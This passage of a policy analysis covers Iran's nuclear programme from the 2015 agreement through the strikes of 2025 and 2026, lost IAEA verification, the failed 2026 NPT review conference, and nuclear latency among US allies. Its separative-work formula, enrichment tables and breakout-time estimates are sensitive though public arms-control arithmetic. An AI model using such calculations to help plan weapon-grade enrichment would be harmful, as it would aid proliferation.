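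The Security Council passed six resolutions between 2006 and 2010 ordering Iran to suspend enrichment. Four of them imposed sanctions, but Iran continued enriching. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Five months later Iran began enriching to 20 per cent, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. From 2012, American and European sanctions sharply reduced its oil sales, and serious negotiations followed.

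### Separative work

The negotiators had to judge how quickly Iran could enrich enough uranium for a bomb if it decided to. That depends on how many centrifuges it has, how good they are and how far it has already enriched its uranium.

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. A plant splits a batch of uranium, the feed, into an enriched product and a depleted leftover called tails. The work this takes is:

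work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. Suppose a plant makes 1 kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent from natural uranium (0.711 per cent), with tails of 0.3 per cent. It needs about 218.25 kilograms of feed and leaves 217.25 kilograms of tails. The work is 1.758 + 217.25 × 5.7713 − 218.25 × 4.8689, or about 193 units.

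If the plant starts with 60 per cent uranium instead, it needs only 1.5 kilograms of feed, and the same formula gives about 4.5 units.

| Starting material | Feed for 1 kg at 90 per cent | Units still needed | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 218 kg | 193 | 0 |
| 3.67 per cent | 27 kg | 69 | 64 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 19 kg | 56 | 71 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 4.6 kg | 18 | 90 per cent |
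| 60 per cent | 1.5 kg | 4.5 | 98 per cent |

A state that has enriched uranium to 60 per cent has already done nearly all the enrichment work needed to reach weapon-grade, which is about 90 per cent.

### The agreement of 2015

On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the others lifted their nuclear sanctions in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that the limits were in place.

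| | Before the talks | JCPOA limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | About 19,000 installed, 10,000 running | 6,104 of the oldest type installed, 5,060 of them enriching | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | Up to 20 per cent | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Enriched uranium | Several tonnes | 300 kg as gas, containing about 203 kg of uranium | 15 years |
| Fordow | Enriching uranium | No uranium on the site | 15 years |
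| Plutonium | Heavy-water reactor under construction at Arak | Reactor to be redesigned, no reprocessing | 15 years for reprocessing |

Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again. The IAEA could monitor the production of centrifuge rotors for 20 years and uranium from the mines for 25, which would have made it hard to equip and supply a secret plant. If Iran objected to an inspection at an undeclared site, the two sides had 14 days to settle the dispute. If they failed, a commission of the parties had seven days to decide, by five votes out of eight, and Iran had three days to comply. The five Western members could therefore outvote Iran, Russia and China. Critics complained that 24 days was long enough to hide evidence. This was a fair concern for paperwork or computer models, but less so for uranium, which swipe samples could still reveal.

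The limits lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. A rough calculation gives similar figures. The IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 means about 28 kilograms of 90 per cent uranium. Assume that each of Iran's oldest centrifuges does 0.9 units of work a year. With 10,000 of them running and plenty of uranium already at 3.67 to 5 per cent, Iran would have needed between two and three months. Under the JCPOA, its 5,060 centrifuges could do about 4,550 units a year. The permitted stock would have supplied just over a quarter of the material, and after allowing for the work already done on it, about 4,400 units would have remained. That is slightly less than a year's work. (This assumes that nothing breaks down and ignores the time needed to reconnect the machines. Making the bomb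 itself would take longer.)

The parties also agreed on a way to restore UN sanctions, known as snapback. If one of them complained of a serious breach, the old Security Council resolutions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so one Western government could restore the sanctions on its own. Russia and China had accepted a process in which they could not use their vetoes to protect Iran, as they normally could.

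Opponents in Washington and Israel objected most to the expiry dates on the deal's limits. After 15 years Iran could lawfully enrich as much uranium as it wanted, and its breakout time could fall to weeks. Supporters replied that the inspections would outlast the limits and that without a deal Iran could expand enrichment that far immediately.

### Withdrawal and expansion, 2018–2025

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the JCPOA on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the agreement had expiry dates and did not cover missiles or Iran's armed allies. The IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits, except for two brief periods when it held slightly too much heavy water.

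Iran kept to the agreement's limits for another year while the Europeans looked for ways to preserve its trade. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its stock of enriched uranium and on enrichment level, and it later started enriching at Fordow again. It resumed enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021. In April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching to 60 per cent. According to the IAEA, no other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT has done so.

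In February 2021 Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the rule requiring early notice of new nuclear facilities. Inspectors have not entered its centrifuge workshops since then, so the IAEA has had no reliable count of Iran's centrifuges for more than five years. Talks on reviving the JCPOA failed in 2022.

A separate dispute concerned Iran's past nuclear activities. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that inspectors had found uranium traces at places Iran had never declared, and that Western officials suspect the traces are evidence of a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003. The investigation began in 2018. By June 2024 the traces at two sites, Turquzabad and Varamin, were still unexplained, according to USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024).

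The IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, of which its inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. With further enrichment, this would have been enough for about ten weapons, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Enriching enough for the first weapon would have taken only about 126 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. The 5,060 old centrifuges that the JCPOA allowed could have done that in ten days, and by 2025 Iran had better ones. Iran also had about 6,000 kilograms enriched to up to 5 per cent, which contained enough uranium-235 for a similar number of weapons but would have needed about twelve times as much work.

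The American withdrawal looks like a mistake if the aim was to lengthen Iran's breakout time. The deal's opponents had feared that its limits would expire in 2030, and Iran had exceeded all the important ones by 2021. But Iran chose how to respond, and it had no convincing civilian use for so much uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

### The strikes of June 2025 and the return of sanctions

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over the undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day (Al-Monitor, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

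Israel attacked Natanz, Isfahan and other sites, and on 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The fighting ended on 24 June. According to the IAEA, the attacks affected seven facilities that had contained nuclear material, including the three enrichment plants then known to be working. The first day's attacks also damaged a plant under construction at Isfahan for turning enriched uranium into metal, the form needed for a bomb. Israel hit centrifuge workshops in Tehran and Karaj as well.

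The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that Iran had no right to suspend its safeguards agreement.

Britain, France and Germany started the snapback on 28 August (UN News, 2025). On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections at every declared site, including the bombed ones. This did not satisfy the Europeans, and on 28 September the UN sanctions returned, along with the Council's old order to stop enriching. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored measures.

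Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites that autumn. In October Grossi said they were "gradually coming back", according to Iran International. On 20 November the IAEA's board demanded a full account of the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iran had already called the agreement void and taken no steps to carry it out.

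### What the war of 2026 hit

In early February 2026 the IAEA saw on satellite images that vehicles were moving regularly around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. Grossi then attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

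News reports disagree about whether the United States and Israel bombed nuclear sites in this second war. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) wrote that Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan had all been attacked again. The IAEA's statements support a narrower conclusion. On 2 March Grossi told the board that he had no indication of damage to any nuclear installation, according to Kyiv Post's *Iran Says Natanz Nuclear Site Hit in US-Israeli Strikes*. The agency withdrew that assessment the next day, because new images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz. It saw no further damage to the plant itself, which the 2025 strikes had already wrecked.

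The IAEA's report of 4 June 2026 lists what it found in satellite images after that:

- damage to other buildings at Natanz that had no nuclear role;
- damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station;
- severe damage to the heavy-water plant near Arak, which the agency calls Khondab and does not count as a nuclear facility.

The report mentions no new damage at Fordow or Isfahan. The Israeli military said it had also hit a uranium processing plant in central Iran in late March, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The United States and Israel therefore struck nuclear sites in 2026, but the IAEA has not confirmed a new hit on any enrichment hall. It was relying on satellite imagery and could easily have missed a hit underground.

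A ceasefire followed in April. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that Pakistan had helped mediate. Under a final settlement, Iran was to deal with its enriched uranium, for instance by diluting it on site under IAEA supervision, according to the agency's latest report, published in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Grossi said any Iranian promise would need "very strong" verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). He had already ruled out the JCPOA as a basis for a new agreement.

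Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. The United States resumed attacks, accusing Iran of breaking the terms on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026).

### A second referral

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and 8 abstentions, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The board had found Iran in breach 15 months earlier. The IAEA's statute requires the board to report such findings, but it had delayed doing so to give Iran more time, according to a statement published by the UK government (2026). Britain, France and Germany had used the same tactic from 2003 to 2005.

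The referral has changed little. Russia and China can veto new sanctions, and the earlier ones were already back in force. On 27 October they tried to stop the Council from discussing the case but lost the vote 11 to 2. At the meeting, the American ambassador asked Iran to explain its failures under its safeguards agreement. Iran's deputy ambassador ignored the question and complained that the Council worried about inspections in Iran while Israel had nuclear weapons, according to Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes* (2026).

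The IAEA still cannot verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Grossi's report of 13 November. It has also lost track of 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In March the agency estimated that slightly more than 200 kilograms of the 60 per cent uranium were still at Isfahan and that some was at Natanz, but it has not been able to check.

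The IAEA is increasingly worried about the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Diplomats think the plant is in the tunnel complex, but the agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran says the plant was also attacked.

Inspectors can still visit Bushehr, where they checked the nuclear material in September and October. That tells them nothing about the missing uranium.

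### What force achieved and what it cost

The case that force worked rests on signs that Iran has neither rebuilt its damaged plants nor resumed enrichment since June 2025. Grossi told the Security Council in October that the IAEA had seen no repair or rebuilding of the plants. Earlier in the year, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, had told Congress in writing that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had not tried to rebuild it, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). Iranian officials also say they have stopped enriching.

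Iran's nuclear programme has suffered a substantial setback. In early June 2025 Iran was days or weeks from having enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb. It now has no enrichment plant known to work, and it has also lost workshops and the unfinished metal plant. American and Israeli intelligence have not said publicly that it has kept enriching uranium in secret. Iraq responded to the bombing of Osirak with a larger secret programme, but there is no public evidence yet that Iran has done the same.

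But much of this evidence is a lack of visible activity in satellite images. Images from early February did show new roofs on damaged buildings at Natanz and Isfahan. Grossi evidently does not count these as reconstruction, and the roofs may simply hide salvage work from satellites. A small enrichment plant would be much harder to spot than the halls at Natanz. Starting with uranium enriched to 60 per cent, about 1,000 of Iran's oldest centrifuges could do the 126 units of enrichment work needed for a first bomb in seven weeks. Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges survived.

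Gabbard's testimony also weakens the case for the second war. Trump said the United States had to attack in February to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, but his intelligence chief thought Iran was not rebuilding. Most experts put Iran years away from a weapon.

Opponents of the strikes argue that the bombing ended the best source of information anyone had about Iran's nuclear programme. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites nearly every day and had measured almost all of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of such material within one month, but by November 2026 it had not checked this stock for 17 months. The agency and Western governments believe most of the uranium survived the 2025 attacks, so the bombing stopped Iran from adding to the stock but also left inspectors unable to check it.

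The war may do lasting damage to the IAEA's ability to account for Iran's enriched uranium. If inspectors return and find every container intact, they can measure the contents and largely account for the stock. If some of the uranium is missing, Iran could say that it is under rubble or leaked out during the bombing, and the IAEA would struggle to prove otherwise. By the IAEA's figures, a gap of 42 kilograms, less than a tenth of the stock, would be enough for one weapon.

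The strikes do not account for all of the lost knowledge. Iran had begun shutting inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops in 2021. Of the 13 declared facilities that the IAEA lists as unaffected by the 2025 attacks, it has been able to inspect only the Bushehr power station since February 2026. The agency repeatedly gave notice of inspections at the Tehran research reactor and a laboratory, but Iran did not let inspectors into either.

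On balance, the strikes delayed any Iranian bomb, probably by more than a year. Iran's breakout time was short before the strikes, but nobody can calculate it now, and its stock of enriched uranium is no longer measured. The delay is worth this loss of knowledge only if Iran's leaders decide not to build a bomb, or if foreign intelligence agencies would detect an attempt in time. Two wars have probably made those leaders want a bomb more.

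### Iran's charge against the inspectors

Iran says it cannot let inspectors in because they would help its enemies bomb it. In its view, the IAEA's findings gave the United States and Israel a pretext to attack, since both wars followed a critical report or vote. It has also accused Grossi of passing the two countries sensitive information about its sites, according to the newsletter Savage Minds. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said on 15 November that the agency probably wanted to see the bombed plants to find out how well American weapons had worked.

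No public evidence shows that the IAEA gave anyone targeting data. The attackers did not need inspectors to find the main sites, since an opposition group had exposed Natanz and Western intelligence had found Fordow. The agency's reports to its members, which regularly reach the press within hours, do give the size of Iran's uranium stock and the names of its plants. The reports helped make the political case for war, but the stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent that they described was real.

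The fear about new inspections is better founded. The United States and Israel could use an up-to-date inventory of the Isfahan tunnels to learn whether their bombs had missed the uranium and where to aim next. Trump has repeatedly threatened more strikes. The State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran complained that this might tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi answered that his staff would try to protect confidential information. American officials had already admitted in 1999 that their agents had worked under cover in the UN commission that inspected Iraq alongside the IAEA.

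Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable". The agency rejects this, and the safeguards agreement contains no exception for war. If a threat of attack were enough to suspend inspections, the states that most worry their neighbours could avoid inspection most easily. But governments drafted the rules assuming that accepting inspection would make a member safer, and Iran was bombed while inspectors were working there.

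On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). On the first day of the 2025 attacks, Grossi had told the board that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility and cited resolutions that call such attacks a violation of international law, but he did not condemn Israel or the United States by name. He now proposes a gradual return to inspections, starting with a revised version of the Cairo agreement. Gharibabadi says the bombed plants will stay closed until the war has ended permanently and the other side has met Iran's conditions.

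## The treaty's review conferences, 1975–2026

In May 2026, during a ceasefire in the war with Iran, the NPT's members ended their eleventh review conference without an agreement. The last dispute was over a paragraph that named Iran. This was the first time three review conferences in a row had failed to reach agreement.

The treaty allows a review conference every five years. Each conference lasts about four weeks, and delegations hold a shorter preparatory meeting in each of the three years before it. At the conference, delegations try to write a final document that judges how well members have kept the treaty and lists what members should do next. The document can't change the treaty, but governments cite its promises in arguments with each other for years. Delegations adopt the document by consensus, so any one of them can block it.

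| Year | Outcome | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Weak final declaration | Slow disarmament by the superpowers |
| 1980 | No agreement | Disarmament, and limits on nuclear exports |
| 1985 | Final declaration | A ban on nuclear tests |
| 1990 | No agreement | Whether to demand a test ban before extending the treaty |
| 1995 | Treaty extended indefinitely, but no agreed review | How long to extend it, and on what conditions |
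| 2000 | Final document with 13 disarmament steps | How firmly to commit to disarmament |
| 2005 | No agreement | Whether the promises of 2000 still counted; procedure took almost three weeks |
| 2010 | Final document with a 64-point plan | Disarmament, and a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2015 | No agreement | A conference on the Middle East zone |
| 2022 | No agreement | Russia's occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station |
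| 2026 | No agreement | Iran |

### 1995: the treaty becomes permanent

The treaty's first 25-year term ended in 1995. Article X let members decide by majority vote, rather than by consensus, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The United States, Britain and Russia wanted a permanent extension. Many non-nuclear states preferred fixed periods, because the nuclear powers would then have had to show some progress on disarmament at each renewal.

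Most experts thought permanent extension of the treaty unlikely, and the United States campaigned hard for it. Linda Gallini, an American diplomat who took part, recalled that the United States made thousands of formal approaches to other governments and searched for every official in the world with a say in the decision. The State Department's small Pacific islands office covered more voting countries than any of its other offices. It flew island leaders to New York, paid for their hotels and instructed them how to vote.

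The conference also adopted a set of principles in which the nuclear powers promised to seek a test-ban treaty by 1996 and early talks on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. To win over the Arab states, it passed a resolution supporting a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. By the end, so many governments supported permanent extension that the conference approved it without a vote.

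Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by the 1996 deadline. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and several have not. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have announced nuclear tests since 1996. The proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction has not been established, and Israel remains outside the NPT.

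The 1995 conference was the only one to change the treaty's legal position. It also took away the non-nuclear states' best bargaining tool, the threat to let the treaty lapse. Since then, they have had to rely on complaints and on the promises made at later conferences.

### The promises of 2000 and 2010

At the next two successful conferences, members agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament (2000) and 64 actions covering all parts of the treaty (2010), as The Astana Times' *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (2026) recounts. Many of these promises are too vague to mark as done or not done, and members have a poor record of keeping the more specific ones.

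| Promise | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2000: bring the test-ban treaty into force | Not in force |
| 2000: negotiate a ban on making fissile material for weapons, if possible within five years | Negotiations have not begun |
| 2000: bring the START II arms treaty into force and preserve the treaty limiting missile defences | START II never took effect, and the United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002 |
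| 2000: refrain from nuclear test explosions until the test ban takes effect | The five nuclear-weapon states have announced none, but the United States accuses China and Russia of testing |
| 2010: bring the New START arms treaty into force | Done in 2011, but the treaty expired in 2026 |
| 2010: hold a conference on the Middle East zone in 2012 | The conference did not take place |

Horovitz and Schneider think these ambitious agreements were possible because American power kept the world fairly stable after the Cold War. The agreements also depended on who governed in Washington. By 2005 President George W. Bush's administration no longer accepted several of the 13 steps, and that year's conference collapsed. In 2009 President Barack Obama called for a world without nuclear weapons, and he signed New START with Russia a month before the 2010 conference opened.

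### What the non-nuclear states complain about

The five nuclear-weapon states can cite large cuts in warheads. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and an estimated 12,187 in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). But most of the cuts came from decisions by the United States and Russia and from treaties between them, and the cuts have nearly stopped.

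The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the 2026 conference that the number of warheads was rising for the first time in decades, which is true only of warheads available for use. Kristensen and Korda estimate that there were 9,745 in January 2026, about 130 more than a year earlier, though part of the rise reflects new information about Russia's arsenal. The overall total is still falling because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads, but new warheads may soon enter service faster than the two countries dismantle old ones.

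New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Treaties had set limits of some kind on these forces since 1972. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Russia offered to respect the limits for another year, and that Russia and China urged Washington at the conference to consider the offer.

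The United States wants talks that include China, whose arsenal is growing faster than any other. SIPRI estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier. China refuses to join and says the countries with the largest arsenals must act first. Its argument is reasonable on numbers, since even 1,000 Chinese warheads would be about a quarter of the American or Russian stockpile. But the United States is unlikely to accept new limits on its forces while China accepts none.

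Britain's and France's smaller arsenals are also set to grow. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260 in 2021. In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal. Neither country will now publish the size of its stockpile.

Nuclear testing may return as well. In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would resume it, citing alleged Chinese and Russian tests. His administration later accused China of having secretly conducted a test in 2020. China says it is keeping to its moratorium. When Horovitz and Schneider wrote in August 2026, it was still uncertain whether any of the three countries would carry out a nuclear explosion.

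Governments also disagree about what Article VI requires. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as hold them, but its opinion is not binding. The United States now argues that the NPT is mainly a treaty against proliferation, according to the European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* (2026). Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, consider disarmament more urgent. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* describes the treaty as a set of linked promises that governments increasingly treat as separate.

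Frustration with Article VI led many states to write their own treaty. In 2017 more than 120 of them adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, often called the ban treaty, which forbids its members to develop, possess or host nuclear weapons. It entered into force in January 2021. The nine nuclear-armed states and most of their allies stayed away from the negotiations, and none of the nine has joined, so it has not removed any warheads. Critics fear that the ban treaty will distract from the NPT's inspections. Its supporters reply that it was meant to fit with the NPT, and so far no state has left one treaty for the other.

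### The shrinking draft of 2026

Expectations were low when the 2026 conference opened on 27 April. The last preparatory meeting, a year earlier, had ended without agreement on an agenda, as Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball reported in *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (2025). On the first day, the United States led objections to Iran's nomination as one of 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post.

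The conference president, Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, tried to avoid the usual deadlock by circulating a short draft after only ten days. It kept to general principles to give delegations less to fight over, but many asked him to put their own demands back in. The first version was 13 pages long, and the fifth, presented on the last day, was eight.

The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the conference's first and last drafts. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) adds that a call for a successor to New START was dropped.

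| Subject | Earlier drafts | Last draft |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Called it urgent and criticised growing arsenals | Called for "constructive dialogue" that might help future talks |
| American and Russian arsenals | Called for talks on a successor to New START | Nothing |
| The 1995 extension | Said it did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely | Nothing |
| Allies that host or rely on nuclear weapons | Expressed concern about possible new arrangements | Nothing |
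| North Korea | Called for denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula | Nothing |
| Zaporizhzhia | Cited the IAEA's five safety principles for the plant | General language on attacks on nuclear sites |
| Iran | Covered its safeguards breaches and the attacks on its nuclear sites | One disputed paragraph |

Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. They also weakened a plan for questioning them about their own conduct. Earlier drafts would have had them present reports for open discussion in every review cycle. According to Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, the last draft limited this to the next cycle and moved it to a "private plenary", which probably meant without outside observers.

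The non-nuclear states did save an important passage supporting the test-ban treaty. The United States tried to remove it, but so many members objected that the last draft still urged the nuclear-weapon states to ratify the treaty.

By the final day, only one paragraph was still in brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. It expressed concern about safeguards breaches in general and said that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". This added nothing to Iran's legal duties under Article II, but Iran objected to being named. It had also complained when the conference president dropped a sentence noting "grave concerns" about the attacks on its nuclear facilities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. The United States insisted on naming Iran and opposed any direct mention of the attacks.

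On 22 May, Viet decided not to present the draft for adoption, saying he wanted to remain neutral. Iran would have blocked a text that kept the sentence about Iran, and the United States would probably have blocked one without it. His decision spared both governments from having to object in public, and each side's supporters could go on blaming the other. The American delegate said his country had been ready to accept the last draft and that Iran had held the members "hostage". The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* cites American insistence on the sentence as a key reason for the failure.

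The United States then proposed to save the section on improving future reviews by adopting it as a separate decision. Russia, China and Iran blocked it, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). China's delegate said members could not pick out one part of a package.

A single regional dispute deadlocked each of the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026, and Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that reviews should not focus on such disputes. That would make agreement easier, but a review of compliance that omits North Korea and Iran is not worth much. Avoiding regional disputes might not have produced agreement in 2026 either. Chatham House thinks another dispute could have blocked the text if the one over Iran had not, while Horovitz and Schneider say it is impossible to know.

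### Do failed conferences matter?

Viet said afterwards that a third failure was "disastrous for this regime". Horovitz and Schneider disagree, arguing that a quarrel in New York does not weaken the mutual restraint at the treaty's core. They note that most delegations were willing to accept a very weak text on the last day and, after the failure, used their closing speeches to defend the treaty.

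If Viet is right, failed conferences should lead members to leave the treaty, resist inspections or ignore export rules, and to give the broken disarmament promises as their reason. If Horovitz and Schneider are right, most members will keep complying whatever happens at the conferences, and those that break the rules will do so because of wars, threats or doubts about their allies.

The record so far supports Horovitz and Schneider. The 1990 conference ended without an agreed document, but the treaty's best years followed, when South Africa, France and China joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal less than three years after the 2000 conference agreed a document, because of its conflict with the United States. Eleven conferences are too few to prove much, but they show no clear link between an agreed document and good behaviour afterwards.

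Most improvements to the regime, such as the suppliers' guidelines, the Additional Protocol and Resolution 1540, also came from outside the review conferences. None required every NPT member to agree.

The damage could be slower and harder to see. Elbahtimy calls it "self-soothing" to say that the treaty can do without agreed documents, because a treaty also needs its members to keep accepting its authority and investing in it. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, notes that no state has left since North Korea but sees a risk that the treaty "simply fades into irrelevance". There were some signs of this in 2026, when the European Leadership Network reported that delegations were smaller and less senior than usual and that only four countries sent a minister to give their opening statement. But turnout is a weak guide, since the treaty survived the 1975 conference, when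 many members stayed away and only Canada sent its foreign minister.

Governments' willingness to accept inspections would be better evidence for or against Viet's warning. The warning would look much stronger if more governments refused the Additional Protocol in protest at the nuclear powers' arsenals, or if some that have it stopped applying it. Even then, the arsenals would be more to blame than the failure to adopt a final document. The last draft of 2026 would have required so little of the nuclear powers that adopting it would hardly have satisfied the states that complain about them.

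Iran could be the treaty's next test, since the attacks on its nuclear sites have given it a reason to leave. If it left and a few other governments followed, that would be a far more serious sign of collapse than another conference without a final document, like the one in New York.

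## Countries that could build weapons next

If Iran left the NPT, Saudi Arabia would be the first country to watch, because its rulers have said they would match an Iranian bomb. But Horovitz and Schneider point out that most of the countries now debating nuclear weapons are American allies. They fear Russia, China or North Korea and have begun to doubt extended deterrence, the American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. As far as outsiders know, none has decided to build a bomb.

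### Latency and hedging

A country has nuclear latency if it has the technology and material to build a bomb fairly quickly but hasn't built one. Some countries acquire this ability as a by-product of a large nuclear power industry. When a government seeks or keeps it as insurance, specialists call this hedging. Outsiders often can't tell whether a country is hedging, because the same plant can serve both purposes and the government itself may be undecided. Neither latency nor hedging breaks the NPT, which bans making the weapon but not the material.

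| Country | What it has | What it lacks | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Power reactors, enrichment, reprocessing and separated plutonium | A weapon | Yes |
| South Korea | Power reactors and a plant that makes fuel from imported uranium | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Yes |
| Turkey | A Russian-built nuclear power station | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Yes |
| Poland | A research reactor and plans for power reactors | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Yes |
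| Saudi Arabia | A research reactor without fuel | Nearly everything | No |

Japan could probably have a simple bomb within a year or two. South Korea would need longer, because it would first have to build a plant to produce the material. The other three are probably a decade or more away unless they get foreign help.

All five belong to the NPT, so to build weapons each would have to violate the treaty or withdraw with three months' notice. If one tested a bomb or broke its safeguards agreement, the United States could demand the return of nuclear goods it had supplied. A test would also trigger sanctions under the Glenn Amendment. Other suppliers could cut off reactor fuel. But the United States lifted its sanctions on India and Pakistan within about three years, and a valued ally might expect similar treatment.

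### South Korea

For several years, polls have found that around 70 per cent of South Koreans want their country to have its own nuclear weapons, though support drops sharply when the question mentions consequences such as sanctions. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said South Korea might build them if the threat from the North grew. That April he reaffirmed the country's non-proliferation commitments in the Washington Declaration, and the United States promised closer consultation on nuclear matters and more visible deployments of its forces. Anderson and colleagues see this as Washington having to "pay more" to keep South Korea non-nuclear. Yoon's successor, Lee Jae Myung, has said the country will keep to the NPT.

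Lee has pursued enrichment, reprocessing and nuclear-powered submarines instead. President Trump backed all three in late 2025, half a century after the United States made South Korea cancel a French reprocessing plant. South Korea still needs American consent to enrich or reprocess material covered by the two countries' nuclear cooperation agreement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*. Horovitz and Schneider therefore overstate the change when they write that the United States now allows South Korea to do both for civilian purposes. An American official said in October 2026 that "a lot of issues" remained.

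South Korea's nuclear submarine project has moved faster at home than in talks with the United States. The country's arms procurement agency approved a plan in November 2026 to start work in 2027 and deploy the first submarine in the late 2030s. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea fast-tracks nuclear submarine project* gives an official cost estimate of 28.9 trillion won, about $21 billion. Talks with the United States opened in June, but a second round planned for July had still not taken place when the agency approved the plan. South Korea wants a separate military fuel agreement, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (2026), and a former vice defence minister expects more conditions now that the Democrats have won both houses of Congress.

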